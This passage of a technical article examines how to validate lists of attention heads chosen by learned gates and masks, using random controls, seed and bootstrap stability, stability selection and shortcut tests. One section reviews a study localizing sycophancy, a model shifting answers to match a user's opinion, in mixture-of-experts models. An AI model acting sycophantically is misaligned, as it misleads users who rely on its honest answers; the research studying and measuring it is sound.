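Wang and Veitch therefore trained the edits. Let $o$ be the outputs of all heads in a layer, laid end to end, and $W$ the output projection. The trained edit adds

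$$\langle a, o \rangle\, W b$$

to the residual stream. The vector $b$ is nonzero only at the chosen heads and sets the direction of the change. The inner product $\langle a, o \rangle$ sets its strength, which can differ for every token. Training made true answers more probable relative to false ones, up to a set margin. For comparison, they also trained such changes at every head in the model, which they treat as full fine-tuning.

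Trained edits at the 16 probe-chosen heads worked about as well as full fine-tuning. But trained edits at the random sets, which had looked useless under ITI, often worked just as well. Edits at five of 24 single heads drawn at random also matched full fine-tuning, and none of those five heads had an accurate probe.

The single-head result largely explains why random sets of 16 do so well. If five in 24 heads are good enough alone, a random set of 16 has about a 98% chance of containing at least one of them. Twenty-four heads are a small sample, and the true share could plausibly be as low as 7%, but even then the chance would be 69%. A list of 40 heads would be even more likely to include one.

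### What this implies for learned gates

The result supports the earlier warning that a successful edit doesn't show that the selected heads are better to edit than other heads. How far this applies to a method such as JoLA is less clear.

This experiment used probes to choose heads, and a probe may be a poor guide to where edits work. *RealControlBench* (2026) found that for one instruction-following task, hundreds of heads tied for the best probe score although ITI needed only 48, so the rule for breaking ties determined the selection. Edit gates learn from the effect of the edit itself and could find better places to edit. The experiment also covers only one model and one dataset, and its random heads weren't equally good, since 19 of the 24 single heads did not match full fine-tuning.

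The edit was also more flexible than JoLA's. Although $b$ can be restricted to one head, $a$ still takes input from all 32 heads in the layer, so a "single-head" edit could use information that the head doesn't carry. The edit has 4,224 trainable numbers (4,096 in $a$ and 128 in $b$), while JoLA's two vectors would have 256 in total for a head of that size. JoLA's edit to a head also depends only on that head's own output. Random heads might therefore do worse under JoLA's edit.

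The probe-chosen heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores, which compare the probabilities of given answers instead of grading what the model writes. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads might be special for what the model "knows" rather than what it generates, but they don't consider their results rigorous evidence of that.

So the heads JoLA selects could still beat random heads, and the team can find out by refitting the vectors on the control sets. If JoLA's heads do better, the team can claim that the gates selected unusually good places to edit. Output gates and patching masks have no vector to refit, so the team can ablate or patch the control sets directly.

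In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of comparison on the same heads. They traced each head's contribution to the right label to find the heads that Llama 3.2 models use to classify Indonesian texts as positive or negative. They then trained only those heads and the model's normalisation layers on 25 to 100 examples in each of four related languages. For the controls, they used the same number of random heads from outside the selection.

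| Model | Heads | Relative fall in Indonesian accuracy after ablation | Accuracy in the new languages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | Selected | 52.8% | 54.4% |
| 1 billion parameters | Random | 14.1% | 53.6% |
| 3 billion parameters | Selected | 53.9% | 58.68% |
| 3 billion parameters | Random | 4.3% | 58.70% |

The selected and random heads differ clearly when ablated but barely when trained. The normalisation layers can't explain the tie in the smaller model, because training them alone raised accuracy only from 49.8% to 50.7%. Nur'aini and colleagues suggest that training uses spare capacity in the random heads. This experiment is stronger evidence than the truthfulness experiment in one respect, because here the selected heads did matter to the original model, and training random heads still worked about as well.

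The selected heads had some advantages over random ones. In the smaller model, training the selected heads gave 40.2% accuracy on emotion classification, compared with 36.1% for random heads. For topic classification, the figures were 69.3% and 64.3%. In the larger model, however, training random heads gave the better topic score, 70.3% against 68.5%. These experiments did not use gates to select the heads, and they changed the heads' weights, which allows a wider range of changes than JoLA's scaling and offset vectors do.

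Simpler edits give mixed results. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) steered heads along directions that separate two kinds of outcome, such as right and wrong final answers. Choosing the heads with the best separation gave no consistent advantage over choosing heads at random on 512 test problems, with the steering strength tuned separately for each choice. By contrast, *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) reports that Soteria, a method that changes selected heads to reduce harmful answers, reduced them much more with its selected heads than with random ones. The thesis calls the gains from random heads marginal, but in one Llama test they lowered the harmfulness score by about a quarter, from 0.42 to 0.32. A team that compared its edited model only with the unedited one would have credited that reduction to its choice of heads.

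## Repeating the training to see whether the same heads return

A list of heads can beat every matched control set even if the same method could have produced many other lists. To check whether the same heads return, a team has to retrain the gates and compare the lists. It can change the random seed, the sample of training examples, or both between runs.

### Changing the seed and changing the examples

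The seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices, such as the gates' starting values, the noise in a Hard-Concrete gate and the order of the examples. If changing only the seed changes the list of selected heads, the examples don't determine which heads to select. Repeating the training on different examples shows whether the list depends on the particular sample used, which is possible even if the list is identical for every seed.

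In the earlier made-up case of 1,024 useless heads, training on 200 examples opens about 326 gates by chance. Because the heads don't interact, training with ten different seeds would open the same gates every time, even though the selection is entirely noise. Training on a new sample of 200 examples would also open about 326 gates, but only about 104 of them would have opened the first time.

A team without fresh examples can split the ones it has. Smaller samples are noisier, so each half of 100 examples opens about 378 gates. If the team draws two halves independently, they have about 50 examples in common, and their lists share about 218 heads. Two halves with no examples in common share about 140, which is what chance predicts. Non-overlapping halves are therefore the fairer test. (If the program sums its loss, the team also has to halve the penalty.)

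A comparison across seeds should also confirm that the seed affects the selection. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, the selected heads were identical across five seeds in three settings that the paper calls deterministic. In a fourth setting, with a random element, three seeds gave lists of 8, 7 and 6 heads, and the two least similar lists shared 5 of their 9 distinct heads. If nothing random enters the selection in the first three settings, the five seeds repeat the same computation, and their agreement doesn't show that the selection is stable.

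Retraining the language model itself from another seed answers a different question. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) examines whether two teams using the same architecture and data would end up with the same attention heads. A team validating a list of heads for one existing model doesn't need to know that.

### How many shared heads to expect by chance

Suppose two runs each select $k$ heads from a pool of $N$. If the second list were random, each of its heads would have a probability of $k/N$ of being on the first list, so the lists would share

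$$k \times \frac{k}{N} = \frac{k^2}{N}$$

heads on average. For lists of different lengths $a$ and $b$, the average is $ab/N$.

The pool used to calculate chance overlap should contain only the heads that the method could have selected. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, trained two patching masks of 32 heads each in three models, one to make the model report a change to its activations and one to suppress such reports. They searched only some of the middle layers, which have 224 heads in Qwen3-4B. In that model, the two masks share 18 heads, about four times the 4.6 that two random lists would share on average. Using all 1,152 heads in the model as the pool would lower the chance overlap to 0.9 and make the observed overlap seem 20 times as large as chance.

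Both masks might also be concentrated in the same layers, which would further raise the overlap expected by chance. The last column accounts for this by applying $ab/N$ to each layer and adding up the results, using the heads that Zou and colleagues list.

| Model | Heads in searched layers | Heads shared by the masks | Expected by chance | Expected by chance, matched by layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
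| Qwen3-4B | 224 | 18 | 4.6 | 6.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128 | 16 | 8.0 | 8.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 128 | 18 | 8.0 | 7.8 |

The overlap between random lists would rarely differ from these averages by more than about four heads, so the observed overlap is clearly above chance in all three models. Because the two masks had different objectives, the overlap suggests that many of the same heads can push the report in either direction. But this is not a seed test, which would compare runs with the same objective, and those runs might agree more or less than these masks did.

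Many papers instead report the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared heads by the number of distinct heads on either list. For Qwen3-4B it is $18/46 = 0.39$. The value expected by chance depends heavily on the length of the lists. If each list contains a fraction $f$ of the pool, that value is about $f/(2-f)$, which is 0.02 for lists with 4% of the heads and 0.33 for lists with half of them. A Jaccard index of 0.35 is therefore far above chance for the short lists but barely above it for the long ones.

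### Ten seeds of Causal Head Gating

Nam and colleagues fit their gates with ten seeds for each of four Llama models and three kinds of task. Across all tasks, 84.0% of heads counted as facilitating or interfering (a score of at least 0.5) in at least one seed, but far fewer kept the same label in all ten. The ranges below cover the four models.

| Task | Facilitating, overall share | Facilitating in every seed | Facilitating in at least one seed |
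|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 25.6% | 0.7–1.5% | 67.9–72.8% |
| Commonsense | 27.4% | 3.0–18.7% | 56.6–75.4% |
| Mathematics | 52.6% | 18.3–38.3% | 74.4–81.1% |

If every seed returned the same syntax heads, the last two columns would both be close to 25.6%. If each seed picked a quarter of the heads at random, about 95% would appear at least once and practically none would appear every time. The syntax results fall between these two cases, closer to the random one. The mathematics lists are much more stable, but most heads that facilitate in at least one seed still don't facilitate in every seed.

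These columns depend on the number of seeds. A head that the method selects in 90% of runs has a 35% chance of appearing in all of ten runs but a 73% chance of appearing in all of three, so it is more informative to report how often each head returns. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of models trained on protein sequences, uses a softer rule and keeps components that appear in at least four of five seeds. That rule kept 149 of the 180 heads that any seed had selected in one model and 102 of 124 in another, which shows that head lists can be fairly stable. Single neurons were much less stable, with 36% and 18% kept.

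More awkwardly, the CHG paper's table of interfering heads shows that some heads facilitate syntax in one seed and interfere with it in another. In the 8-billion-parameter model, 68.5% of heads facilitated syntax in at least one seed and 59.2% interfered in at least one. These add up to 127.7%, so at least 27.7% of heads received both labels, nearly always in different seeds. In the other three models, the minimum is between 19% and 29%. Redundancy alone would make a head alternate between facilitating and irrelevant, not between facilitating and interfering. The labels could change because a head's role depends on which other heads are active, as Nam and colleagues argue, or because the fits are noisy.

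The paper also reports 54 correlations between models, one for each combination of six pairs of models, three tasks and three scores. They are very high, at least 0.949 and 0.992 on average, but they can't measure whether the method finds the same heads, because models of different sizes have different numbers of heads and no head in one corresponds to a particular head in another. Nam and colleagues introduce the correlations as a measure of how similar the distributions of scores are, so they probably correlated the distribution curves or the sorted scores, though they don't explain the calculation exactly. High values would then be easy to get. For example, a sorted list of evenly spread random numbers and a sorted list of random numbers from a bell curve correlate at about 0.98, even though the numbers are unrelated. The correlations therefore suggest only that the models have similar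 shares of high-scoring and low-scoring heads.

### Noise or several sufficient sets

Nam and colleagues interpret the changing lists as evidence that the models contain several sets of heads, each sufficient for the task, and that training with different seeds finds different sets. Much of each list could also be noise. Two tests can help distinguish these explanations. The first keeps only one seed's heads and measures performance on held-out data. The second removes several seeds' heads together from the full model.

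| Test | If the lists are mostly noise | If there are several sufficient sets |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only one seed's set | Works no better than random sets of the same size | Works nearly as well as the full model |
| Remove one seed's set | Does little damage | Does little damage, because another set remains |
| Remove several sets together | Does about as much damage as removing equally many random heads | Does much more damage than that |

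Removing one set at a time doesn't distinguish the two readings. The third test needs fairly short lists. For syntax, the ten CHG lists together cover about 70% of the heads. Removing that many would break any model, so it would be better to remove two or three lists at a time. A mixture is also possible, in which a few heads matter and return every time, and the rest of each list is noise. The frequently selected heads should then work well alone, and the rest of each list should not. For edit gates, the equivalent of the first test is to refit the edits at each seed's heads and compare them with edits at matched controls.

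Some evidence suggests that the CHG lists are not all noise. Nam and colleagues used patching to find heads that carry task information. Separately, they fit the gates 10 or 20 times per task and took each head's highest facilitation score. The heads found by patching scored significantly higher than the others. Taking the maximum is lenient, but they did so for both groups.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched directly for several sufficient sets. They trained a mask over the connections between GPT-2's components on the task of choosing the right name, then trained a second mask with an extra penalty for reusing connections from the first. The masks kept 1,158 and 1,289 of about 32,500 connections. With either mask, and all other connections set to zero, the model chose the right name 100% of the time. The two masks shared only 96 connections, a Jaccard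 index of 4.1%.

The overlap is about twice what chance would produce, although the paper describes it as close to chance. By the formula above, two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 connections, and these share 96 even though the training discouraged overlap. Some of the shared connections may be hard to replace, or both masks may favour the same parts of the network.

Another result doesn't fit simple redundancy. When the researchers removed the first set and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46.2%, no better than guessing between two names. If the second set could take over whenever the first was missing, the model should still have done the task, since 1,193 of the second set's 1,289 connections were in place. Either the 96 shared connections are essential to both sets, or the second set works only when most of the model is switched off. The training had also favored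 sets whose removal breaks the task. The experiment is good evidence that a trained mask can find several sufficient sets, but not that the intact model uses each of them. There is better evidence of such use in earlier work on Llama-2 7B, described in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), where several parallel pathways wrote the answer at the same time, each drawing on a different part of the prompt.

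### What happens when the examples change

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how much circuits depend on the data. They searched for circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, using gradient-based estimates of each connection's importance rather than learned gates. For each task, they repeated the whole search on 100 bootstrap samples, each drawn with replacement from the original dataset and equal to it in size.

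Averaged over models and tasks, two such circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.561, which would mean sharing about 29 heads if each had 40. The choice of method sometimes mattered more. On one task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one change of settings produced a circuit with a Jaccard index of only 0.086 relative to the typical circuit.

These circuits were often poor as well as unstable. Under bootstrap sampling, they gave a different answer from the full model on 44% of inputs on average. They therefore tend to fail the first test in the table above, so their instability is weak evidence that several sufficient sets exist. The Llama circuits for choosing a name also had only 3 to 12 connections, and replacing one connection in a circuit of six lowers the Jaccard index to 0.71.

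The circuits changed less when Méloux and colleagues paraphrased the prompts (0.799) than when they resampled the examples. They take this as a sign that the general mechanism is fairly robust to changes in wording. But they didn't paraphrase the prompts for subject-verb agreement, one of the three tasks, so the two averages don't cover the same tasks.

Part of the instability comes from using gradients to estimate each connection's effect. In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues also measured these effects exactly, and each typically varied between inputs by about half its average size. Averaging over 200 examples reduces that to an error of about 3.5%, which would reorder connections near the cut-off but not remove a strong one. The gradient estimates often varied by more than their own average. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, used a more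 accurate estimate and found that circuits from four separate samples of 1,000 examples agreed as well as before or better.

They also found a cause of variation that more accurate estimates can't remove. When they searched for a circuit on each prompt separately in GPT-2 small, the subject-verb prompts fell into two groups of templates. Circuits overlapped a lot within each group but hardly at all between groups. A list trained on a mixture of templates could therefore change whenever the mixture changes, so it makes sense to keep the proportions fixed between runs or train the gates on each template separately.

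Méloux and colleagues distinguish instability from non-identifiability, in which even unlimited data wouldn't single out one circuit. More data can help tell them apart. If lists from separate samples agree increasingly well as the samples grow from 200 to 2,000 examples, most of the disagreement was noise. If agreement levels off and the lists fall into a few distinct groups, several solutions are more likely.

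One tentative proposal is to call a circuit stable only if the mean Jaccard index is at least 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Two lists of 40 heads would need to share about 36 heads to reach 0.8. The threshold is sensible for short lists, but two lists that each contain 90% of all heads would pass it by chance.

### Stability selection

Statisticians faced the same problem with the Lasso, a regression method that penalises the sum of the absolute coefficients so that many become zero. Suppose two predictors are identical. Giving one a coefficient of 1 and the other 0 produces the same predictions and the same penalty as the reverse, so neither choice is better. If the predictors are merely very similar, the Lasso tends to keep the one that fits the sample slightly better, and another sample can reverse the choice. Gates on heads that carry similar information behave in much the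 same way.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, proposed a remedy that works with almost any selection method:

1. Draw a random half of the examples, without replacement.
2. Run the selection on that half and record which variables it picks.
3. Repeat this many times. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) considers 100 repeats enough in most situations.
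4. Keep the variables that appear in at least a fraction $\pi$ of the runs, usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

They tested stability selection on 115 bacterial samples, using measurements of 4,088 genes to predict vitamin production. To create variables known to be noise, they shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples. The Lasso, with its penalty chosen by cross-validation (prediction accuracy on held-out samples), selected 14 shuffled genes. The first four genes chosen by stability selection were all unshuffled. A version that also randomised the penalty ranked all six unshuffled genes above every shuffled one. Choosing $\lambda$ for gates by held-out accuracy could likewise produce lists of heads that are too long.

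The method comes with a limit on the expected number of false selections, $E(V)$. If each run selects $q$ of $p$ variables on average, then

$$E(V) \leq \frac{1}{2\pi - 1} \cdot \frac{q^2}{p}$$

With 1,024 heads and 40 selected per run, the limit is about 2 false heads at a cutoff of 0.9 and about 8 at a cutoff of 0.6. If each run selects a quarter of the heads, as CHG does for syntax, the limit is about 84 even at 0.9, which is too loose to be useful. If the team tries several values of $\lambda$, $q$ must count every head selected at any of them.

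The limit assumes that the method does no worse than random guessing and that all useless variables are equally likely to be selected. The second assumption is doubtful for heads, because a useless head with a large output changes the loss more than one with a small output. *Variable selection with error control* (2011) describes a variant that uses pairs of non-overlapping halves of the data, and the limit holds for any number of pairs.

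With 1,024 useless heads and 200 examples, a cutoff of 0.9 would reduce the false selections from 326 to about 41. These heads remain because all the halves come from the same 200 examples, so a head that looks good by chance in the full sample also looks good in most halves. As before, a higher $\lambda$ would exclude these heads but also many heads with small true gains, so the team still needs more data.

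Redundant heads cause the opposite error. If two heads are equally good and each run selects only one of them, each appears in about half of the runs, and a cutoff of 0.6 excludes both. Meinshausen and Bühlmann suggest also counting how often a run selects at least one member of a related group, which for this pair would be every run. A team can look for two heads that rarely appear together although nearly every run selects one or the other, and then test the pair by ablating both.

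### When every seed agrees

In *THESIS-MoE*, Hassani, Abbas and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of a model to change its answer to match the user's opinion, in three mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model has many alternative MLPs ("experts") and uses only some of them for each token. Hassani and colleagues used gates to control how strongly the program subtracts a fixed "belief direction" from the outputs of attention heads, experts and whole blocks. The gates edited a consistent set of components across three seeds, so they conclude that the localization is a property of the model and not of a single run.

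The second half of that conclusion is reasonable. Each seed resampled both the fitting data and the gates' starting values, which makes this a better test than changing the starting values alone. However, the paper presents the agreement as a heat map without giving a number for the overlap, and how strong the agreement is depends on how many components the gates could select from. In one place, the paper describes placing gates only on components that an earlier search had found, which in the model OLMoE would be 22 heads, experts and blocks. Elsewhere, it describes the chosen configuration as starting from all components. If there were only 22 candidates and each run edited 15, two runs that selected components at random would share about 10.

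The first half of the conclusion goes further than the evidence. The examples for all three seeds came from one collection of multiple-choice questions. The researchers made the neutral version of each question by removing the user's stated belief, so the two versions differ in wording as well as opinion. A gate that responds to some feature of the removed text, and not to the opinion, would open in every seed. Resampling can't expose this, because every sample contains the same difference in wording. Likewise, if C is too often the right answer in the invented quiz dataset, it will be too often right in nearly every half of the dataset, so stability selection would select the heads that favour C close to 100% of the time.

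Hassani and colleagues ruled out one such shortcut by balancing the questions so that neither answer label matched the user's opinion more often than the other. In their earlier search, they also swapped activations between the two versions of a question to find components that affect the answer. This gives causal evidence independent of the gates, but it comes from the same collection of questions. The results from the three seeds therefore support a claim about these models only on these questions. To support a broader claim about the models, the gates would have to select the same components when trained on sycophancy questions from another source, with different wording and a different answer format.

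## Testing whether the gates learned a shortcut in one dataset

Gates that rely on a shortcut present throughout a dataset can pass every test described so far. Ablating the selected heads lowers the score, ablating matched controls lowers it less, and every seed returns the same heads. The heads do cause the lower loss, but they may do so through the answer format, the position of the right option or a cue word, in which case "quiz heads" is the wrong name for them.

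### Writing an allowed answer and choosing the right one

A multiple-choice question asks a model to do two things: write one of the allowed answers, and choose the right one. The loss splits accordingly:

$$-\log P(\text{right}) = -\log P(\text{allowed}) - \log P(\text{right} \mid \text{allowed})$$

Suppose a question has two options, and the model gives them a combined probability of 5%, split evenly. The first term is then 3.0 nats and the second is 0.69. An edit that makes the model always write one of the two options lowers the loss by 3.0 nats, even if the model still guesses between them. An edit that only improves the choice, so that the model is right 70% of the time and gives its choice 70% of the combined probability, lowers the loss by 0.08 nats. With a penalty of 0.1 per gate, a gate would open for the first edit but not for the second.

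If a team fits a mask to a single question whose answer is "no", the mask can keep just the heads that make "no" more likely, and the masked model will answer correctly. The team chose those heads with the answer in view, so the result doesn't show that the model could have done without the others. Fitting one mask to many questions with varied answers mostly prevents this, but not if the answers follow a pattern. Zou and colleagues build on several earlier trained masks from interpretability research, including the one in *How Do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* by De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020).

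### What the WinoGrande scores leave open

The two parts of the loss are hard to tell apart in the WinoGrande results for JoLA, the edit-gate method. WinoGrande is a set of fill-in-the-blank sentences with two options each. Lai and colleagues trained on 200 examples and counted an answer as right only if it exactly matched the expected label, such as "option1". The last column below shows how much of JoLA's gain a model could get just by reaching 50%, the score expected from guessing if each option is right half the time.

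| Model | Original | LoRA | JoLA | JoLA's gain, in points | Gain available from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 2.45% | 29.13% | 49.33% | 46.88 | 46.88 |
| 3 billion parameters | 5.05% | 43.28% | 56.67% | 51.62 | 44.95 |
| 70 billion parameters | 29.83% | 56.54% | 70.26% | 40.43 | 20.17 |

The smallest model originally scored 2.45%, far below chance. If it had always written "option1" or "option2", the two allowed answers, it would have had to choose the wrong one 97.55% of the time, which would require knowing nearly all the answers. It's much more likely that most of its outputs weren't allowed answers. With JoLA's edits it scores at about chance, so the whole gain could come from learning to write one of the two allowed answers.

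For the 3-billion-parameter model, guessing could account for 87% of the gain. The remaining 6.67 points are probably real if the test set is large, since the standard error with 1,000 questions would be about 1.6 points. JoLA's lead over LoRA in the two smaller models may also just mean that JoLA taught the format better, because LoRA's scores are below 50%.

Another of their results suggests that format strongly affects scores under this method. On BoolQ, a set of true-or-false questions, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 41.99% without edits and 9.69% with RED, an earlier editing method. An edit that destroyed the model's knowledge but left the format intact should have produced a score near 50%.

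The 70-billion-parameter model is different because guessing can't produce 70.26%. The edited model can clearly do some of the task, but this doesn't show that the edits gave it the ability. The original model might have written an allowed answer to 42% of the questions and been right on 70% of those, which would give a score of about 30%. The edits would then only have needed to correct the format. Or it might have written an allowed answer to 60% of the questions and guessed, which would give the same score. In that case, the edits improved its choice of answers too.

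Reporting the share of allowed answers before and after editing would help separate these cases. Accuracy among the allowed answers is less reliable, because the original model may have followed the format more often on easy questions. A better measurement compares the log-probabilities of the two options on every question, ignoring anything else the model writes. Asking each question with the options in both orders cancels out a general preference for "option1". If the original 70-billion-parameter model already prefers the right option about 70% of the time, the edits mostly taught it the format. If it does so only about half the time, the edits improved its choice between the options.

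The same measurement works for individual heads. The team closes one edit gate at a time and checks whether the share of allowed answers falls or the preference for the right option weakens. Either kind of improvement is useful to someone who just wants a model that answers in the right format, and which one occurred matters only for interpreting the selected heads.

### New formats, missing information and misleading cues

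The easiest test for a shortcut is to ask the same questions in a new format. The team can rename the options, change their order or ask for a free-form answer, while keeping the selected heads and any edits fixed. This requires no new training.

Zou and colleagues did this with the patching masks in their introspection study. Each prompt lists ten labelled words. The researchers either add a vector representing a concept to the model's activations at one of these words or leave the activations alone. The model must then give the label of the altered word or answer "none". Of the two masks compared earlier, one makes the model report a change in unaltered runs, and the other suppresses such reports in altered runs. The researchers call the selected heads "gate heads" because they seem to control whether the model reports a change, but these heads have no learned gates attached.

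They selected the heads using the digits 0 to 9, in order, as labels. On validation data, both masks had larger effects than random sets of 32 heads from the same layers. They then reused the heads, without selecting again, with shuffled digits and with letters and number words in both ordered and shuffled form. These are the averages over all six label settings, including the original one:

| Model | "None" in altered runs, before and after patching | A position in unaltered runs, before and after patching |
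|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.7% → 81.5% | 10.6% → 41.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.3% → 60.7% | 37.2% → 69.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 23.8% → 80.7% | 12.2% → 62.6% |

Patching moved the answers in the intended direction in all 18 combinations of model and label setting, so the heads' effect doesn't depend on the digits used to select them. But the settings differ in ways the averages don't show. With shuffled digits, for example, Llama answers "none" in only 13% of unaltered runs, so a mask can't add many reports.

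The new label settings lack the comparison with random heads, so it's unclear how much of the advantage carried over.

 

The word "none" also stays the same in all six settings. A set of heads that only made this word more or less likely would pass all of these tests, so the natural next step is to replace "none" with another word.

A test that takes slightly more work removes the part of the question that determines the answer. For example, the sentence "The lamp didn't fit in the box because the _ was too small" has the options "lamp" and "box". Without the words "too small", nobody can know which option is right, so any accuracy above 50% must come from some other cue. If the edited 1-billion-parameter model still scored about 49% on such questions while the original stayed near 2%, JoLA would have kept nearly all of its gain without the information needed to answer them.

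Zou and colleagues ran a comparable check on their task by replacing the concept vector with a random vector of the same length. The models then named the altered position in 0.84%, 6.71% and 0% of trials, compared with 48% to 84% for concept vectors with the same labels, so the size of the disturbance alone doesn't explain the reports. But this check didn't use patching, so it validates the task more than the selected heads. To test the heads, the team would copy the heads' outputs from runs with random vectors and see whether reports stay rare.

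The next test uses examples in which the cue points to the wrong answer. This takes more work because the team first has to guess what the cue is. The team can look for candidates by training a simple classifier on surface features, such as the position and length of each option, and checking whether it predicts the right answers better than chance.

In the invented quiz model, suppose that C is the right answer to half of the questions, and that the original model scores 60% wherever the right answer is. The edited model scores 94% when C is right and 50% when it isn't, for an average of 72%. If the team shuffles the options so that each of the four positions is right equally often, the edited model's score drops to 61%, and its gain over the original falls from 12 points to 1. On questions where C is always wrong, it scores 50%, ten points worse than the original.

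Closing the gates one at a time can then show which heads the shortcut depends on. If an edit pushes the model toward C, closing its gate should lower accuracy on questions where C is right and raise it where C is wrong. If the edit helps the model answer the questions, closing its gate should lower accuracy on both groups.

### How well selections carry over to other data

The test that takes the most work uses a second dataset for the same ability, ideally from another source and with different wording and a different answer format. A new subset of the old data is a much weaker test. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* repeated its search on a smaller set of 3,076 prompt pairs and mostly recovered the same ranked connections in all four models. But both sets came from one pool of prompts, so any shortcut in the pool could have affected both searches.

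*Certified Circuits* (2026) repeats the search on versions of the dataset with examples deleted, then labels each component as in, out or undecided according to how often the search selects it. The label "in" carries a formal guarantee that adding, removing or swapping a limited number of examples won't change the decision. This guarantee can't rule out a shortcut, because the regularity behind the shortcut remains in the unchanged examples. The paper also argues that a circuit that changes under such edits can't be expected to transfer to different data.

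*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* weakens that argument. The researchers used a task that required copying a word from earlier in a sequence, and varied only how common the words were. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with ACDC, a method that removes connections that barely affect the model's predictions. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, pairs of circuits for different word-frequency bands had an average Jaccard index of only 0.366. Pairs for the same band overlapped only slightly more, with an average of 0.385.

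Despite this low overlap, the circuits often worked on each other's data. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words were 92.1% accurate on more common words, while circuits found with common words were 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. The paper attributes the difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. On a second task, matching verbs to subjects, the difference was reversed in four of the five models, so a team should test transfer in both directions.

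The researchers also took the connections found for only one frequency band and added them to the connections shared by all conditions. The resulting accuracy gain on the other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the original band, while adding the same number of random connections helped very little. So different lists of connections don't necessarily reflect different mechanisms, and comparing the lists can't replace running each one on the other dataset.

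The transfer tests could have found real differences. In small transformers trained to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, the same procedure detected that the rules used different components, and ablations confirmed it. However, the main experiment changed only the words of the prompts, not their structure, so a shortcut based on that structure would carry over perfectly. Lists of heads may also transfer more easily than these circuits, because an open output gate keeps all of a head's outgoing connections. In this study, keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

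Contrastive Causal Head Gating, which trains gates to keep performance on one dataset and destroy it on another, can test whether the gates generalize across tasks. Nam and colleagues used six simple word tasks, such as translating from English to French or turning singular nouns into plurals. Each task came in two formats, one with ten worked examples and one with a written instruction and a single example. They trained the gates on five tasks to keep performance on one format and destroy it on the other, then tested them on the sixth.

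On held-out tasks, the gates still suppressed the format they were trained to forget, but they did not always preserve the one they were trained to keep. With singular and plural nouns held out, gates trained to keep worked examples lowered accuracy with worked examples only from 98% to 92%, while accuracy with instructions fell from 98% to 0%. Gates trained to keep instructions lowered accuracy with instructions from 98% to 21%, and accuracy with worked examples again fell to 0%. Across the six tasks, accuracy in the kept format held up in three when the gates kept instructions and in four when they kept worked examples. Only English-to-French translation and changing verbs from present to past held up in both cases.

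A score of 0% on the forgotten format is weak evidence, because closing enough heads would break almost anything. Cases where the other format still works are much more informative, because general damage should have affected both. The drop to 21% suggests that the gates had closed heads that the noun task needs, and Nam and colleagues likewise conclude that understanding a task and carrying it out may share heads. Closing the same number of randomly chosen heads would show how unusual the successful cases are.

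The same loss could help filter out a format shortcut. Suppose the dataset to keep contains intact questions and the dataset to forget contains the same questions without their decisive words. A head that only helps the model write an allowed answer lowers both losses by about the same amount, so its contribution cancels out. The gates might instead learn to make the model break the format whenever part of a question is missing, so the team would still need to check how often the model gives an allowed answer.

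### Separating the choice of heads from the edits

When JoLA's edits fail on a second dataset, the heads or the vectors could be the cause. To separate the two, the team uses a crossed design. It trains gates on dataset A and, separately, on dataset B, and adds random sets of heads matched by layer. It then discards the vectors and fits new ones at each set of heads, once on A and once on B, keeping the number of heads and the training budget the same throughout.

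The invented results below show the improvement on held-out questions from B, in percentage points. In each cell, the first number is for vectors refitted on A and the second is for vectors refitted on B.

| Heads from A's gates | Heads from B's gates | Random heads | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 / 10 | 9 / 11 | 3 / 4 | The choice of heads and the edits both carry over |
| 1 / 10 | 1 / 11 | 0 / 4 | The choice of heads carries over, but A's edits don't |
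| 1 / 4 | 1 / 11 | 0 / 4 | A's gates chose heads that are no better than random for B |
| 9 / 11 | 9 / 11 | 9 / 11 | The edits carry over, but the choice of heads doesn't matter |

In the second row, A's gates selected good places to edit, but the vectors fitted there learned something specific to A. They may have learned a misleading cue or just A's answer format, and comparing the log-probabilities of the options would help to tell which. The third row also has several possible causes. If A's heads beat random heads on held-out questions from A, the gates probably picked up something particular to that dataset. Otherwise, the list of heads may be mostly noise.

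Even the first row doesn't rule out a shortcut that both datasets share. Lai and colleagues use one prompt template for all eight of their commonsense datasets. PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, has two options per question, like WinoGrande. Heads that help a model choose between two labelled options could therefore help on both datasets even if the two require no reasoning in common. A better dataset to pair with WinoGrande would require the model to write the missing noun.

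The sentiment experiment by Nur'aini and colleagues fills in part of such a table. After training on related languages, heads selected on Indonesian tied with random heads. This resembles the last row, though the researchers didn't include heads selected on those related languages.

With 20 random sets, the full design needs 44 refits, because each of the 22 sets of heads is fitted on two datasets. Lai and colleagues report that JoLA usually converged within two GPU-hours on an 8-billion-parameter model with 200 examples. If each refit needs a similar amount of compute, the whole experiment would take up to about 88 GPU-hours. The test needs much less compute for output gates. The team keeps only the heads selected on A, measures performance on B, and compares the result with the results for the heads selected on B and for random heads.

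## Testing gates on models where the right heads are known

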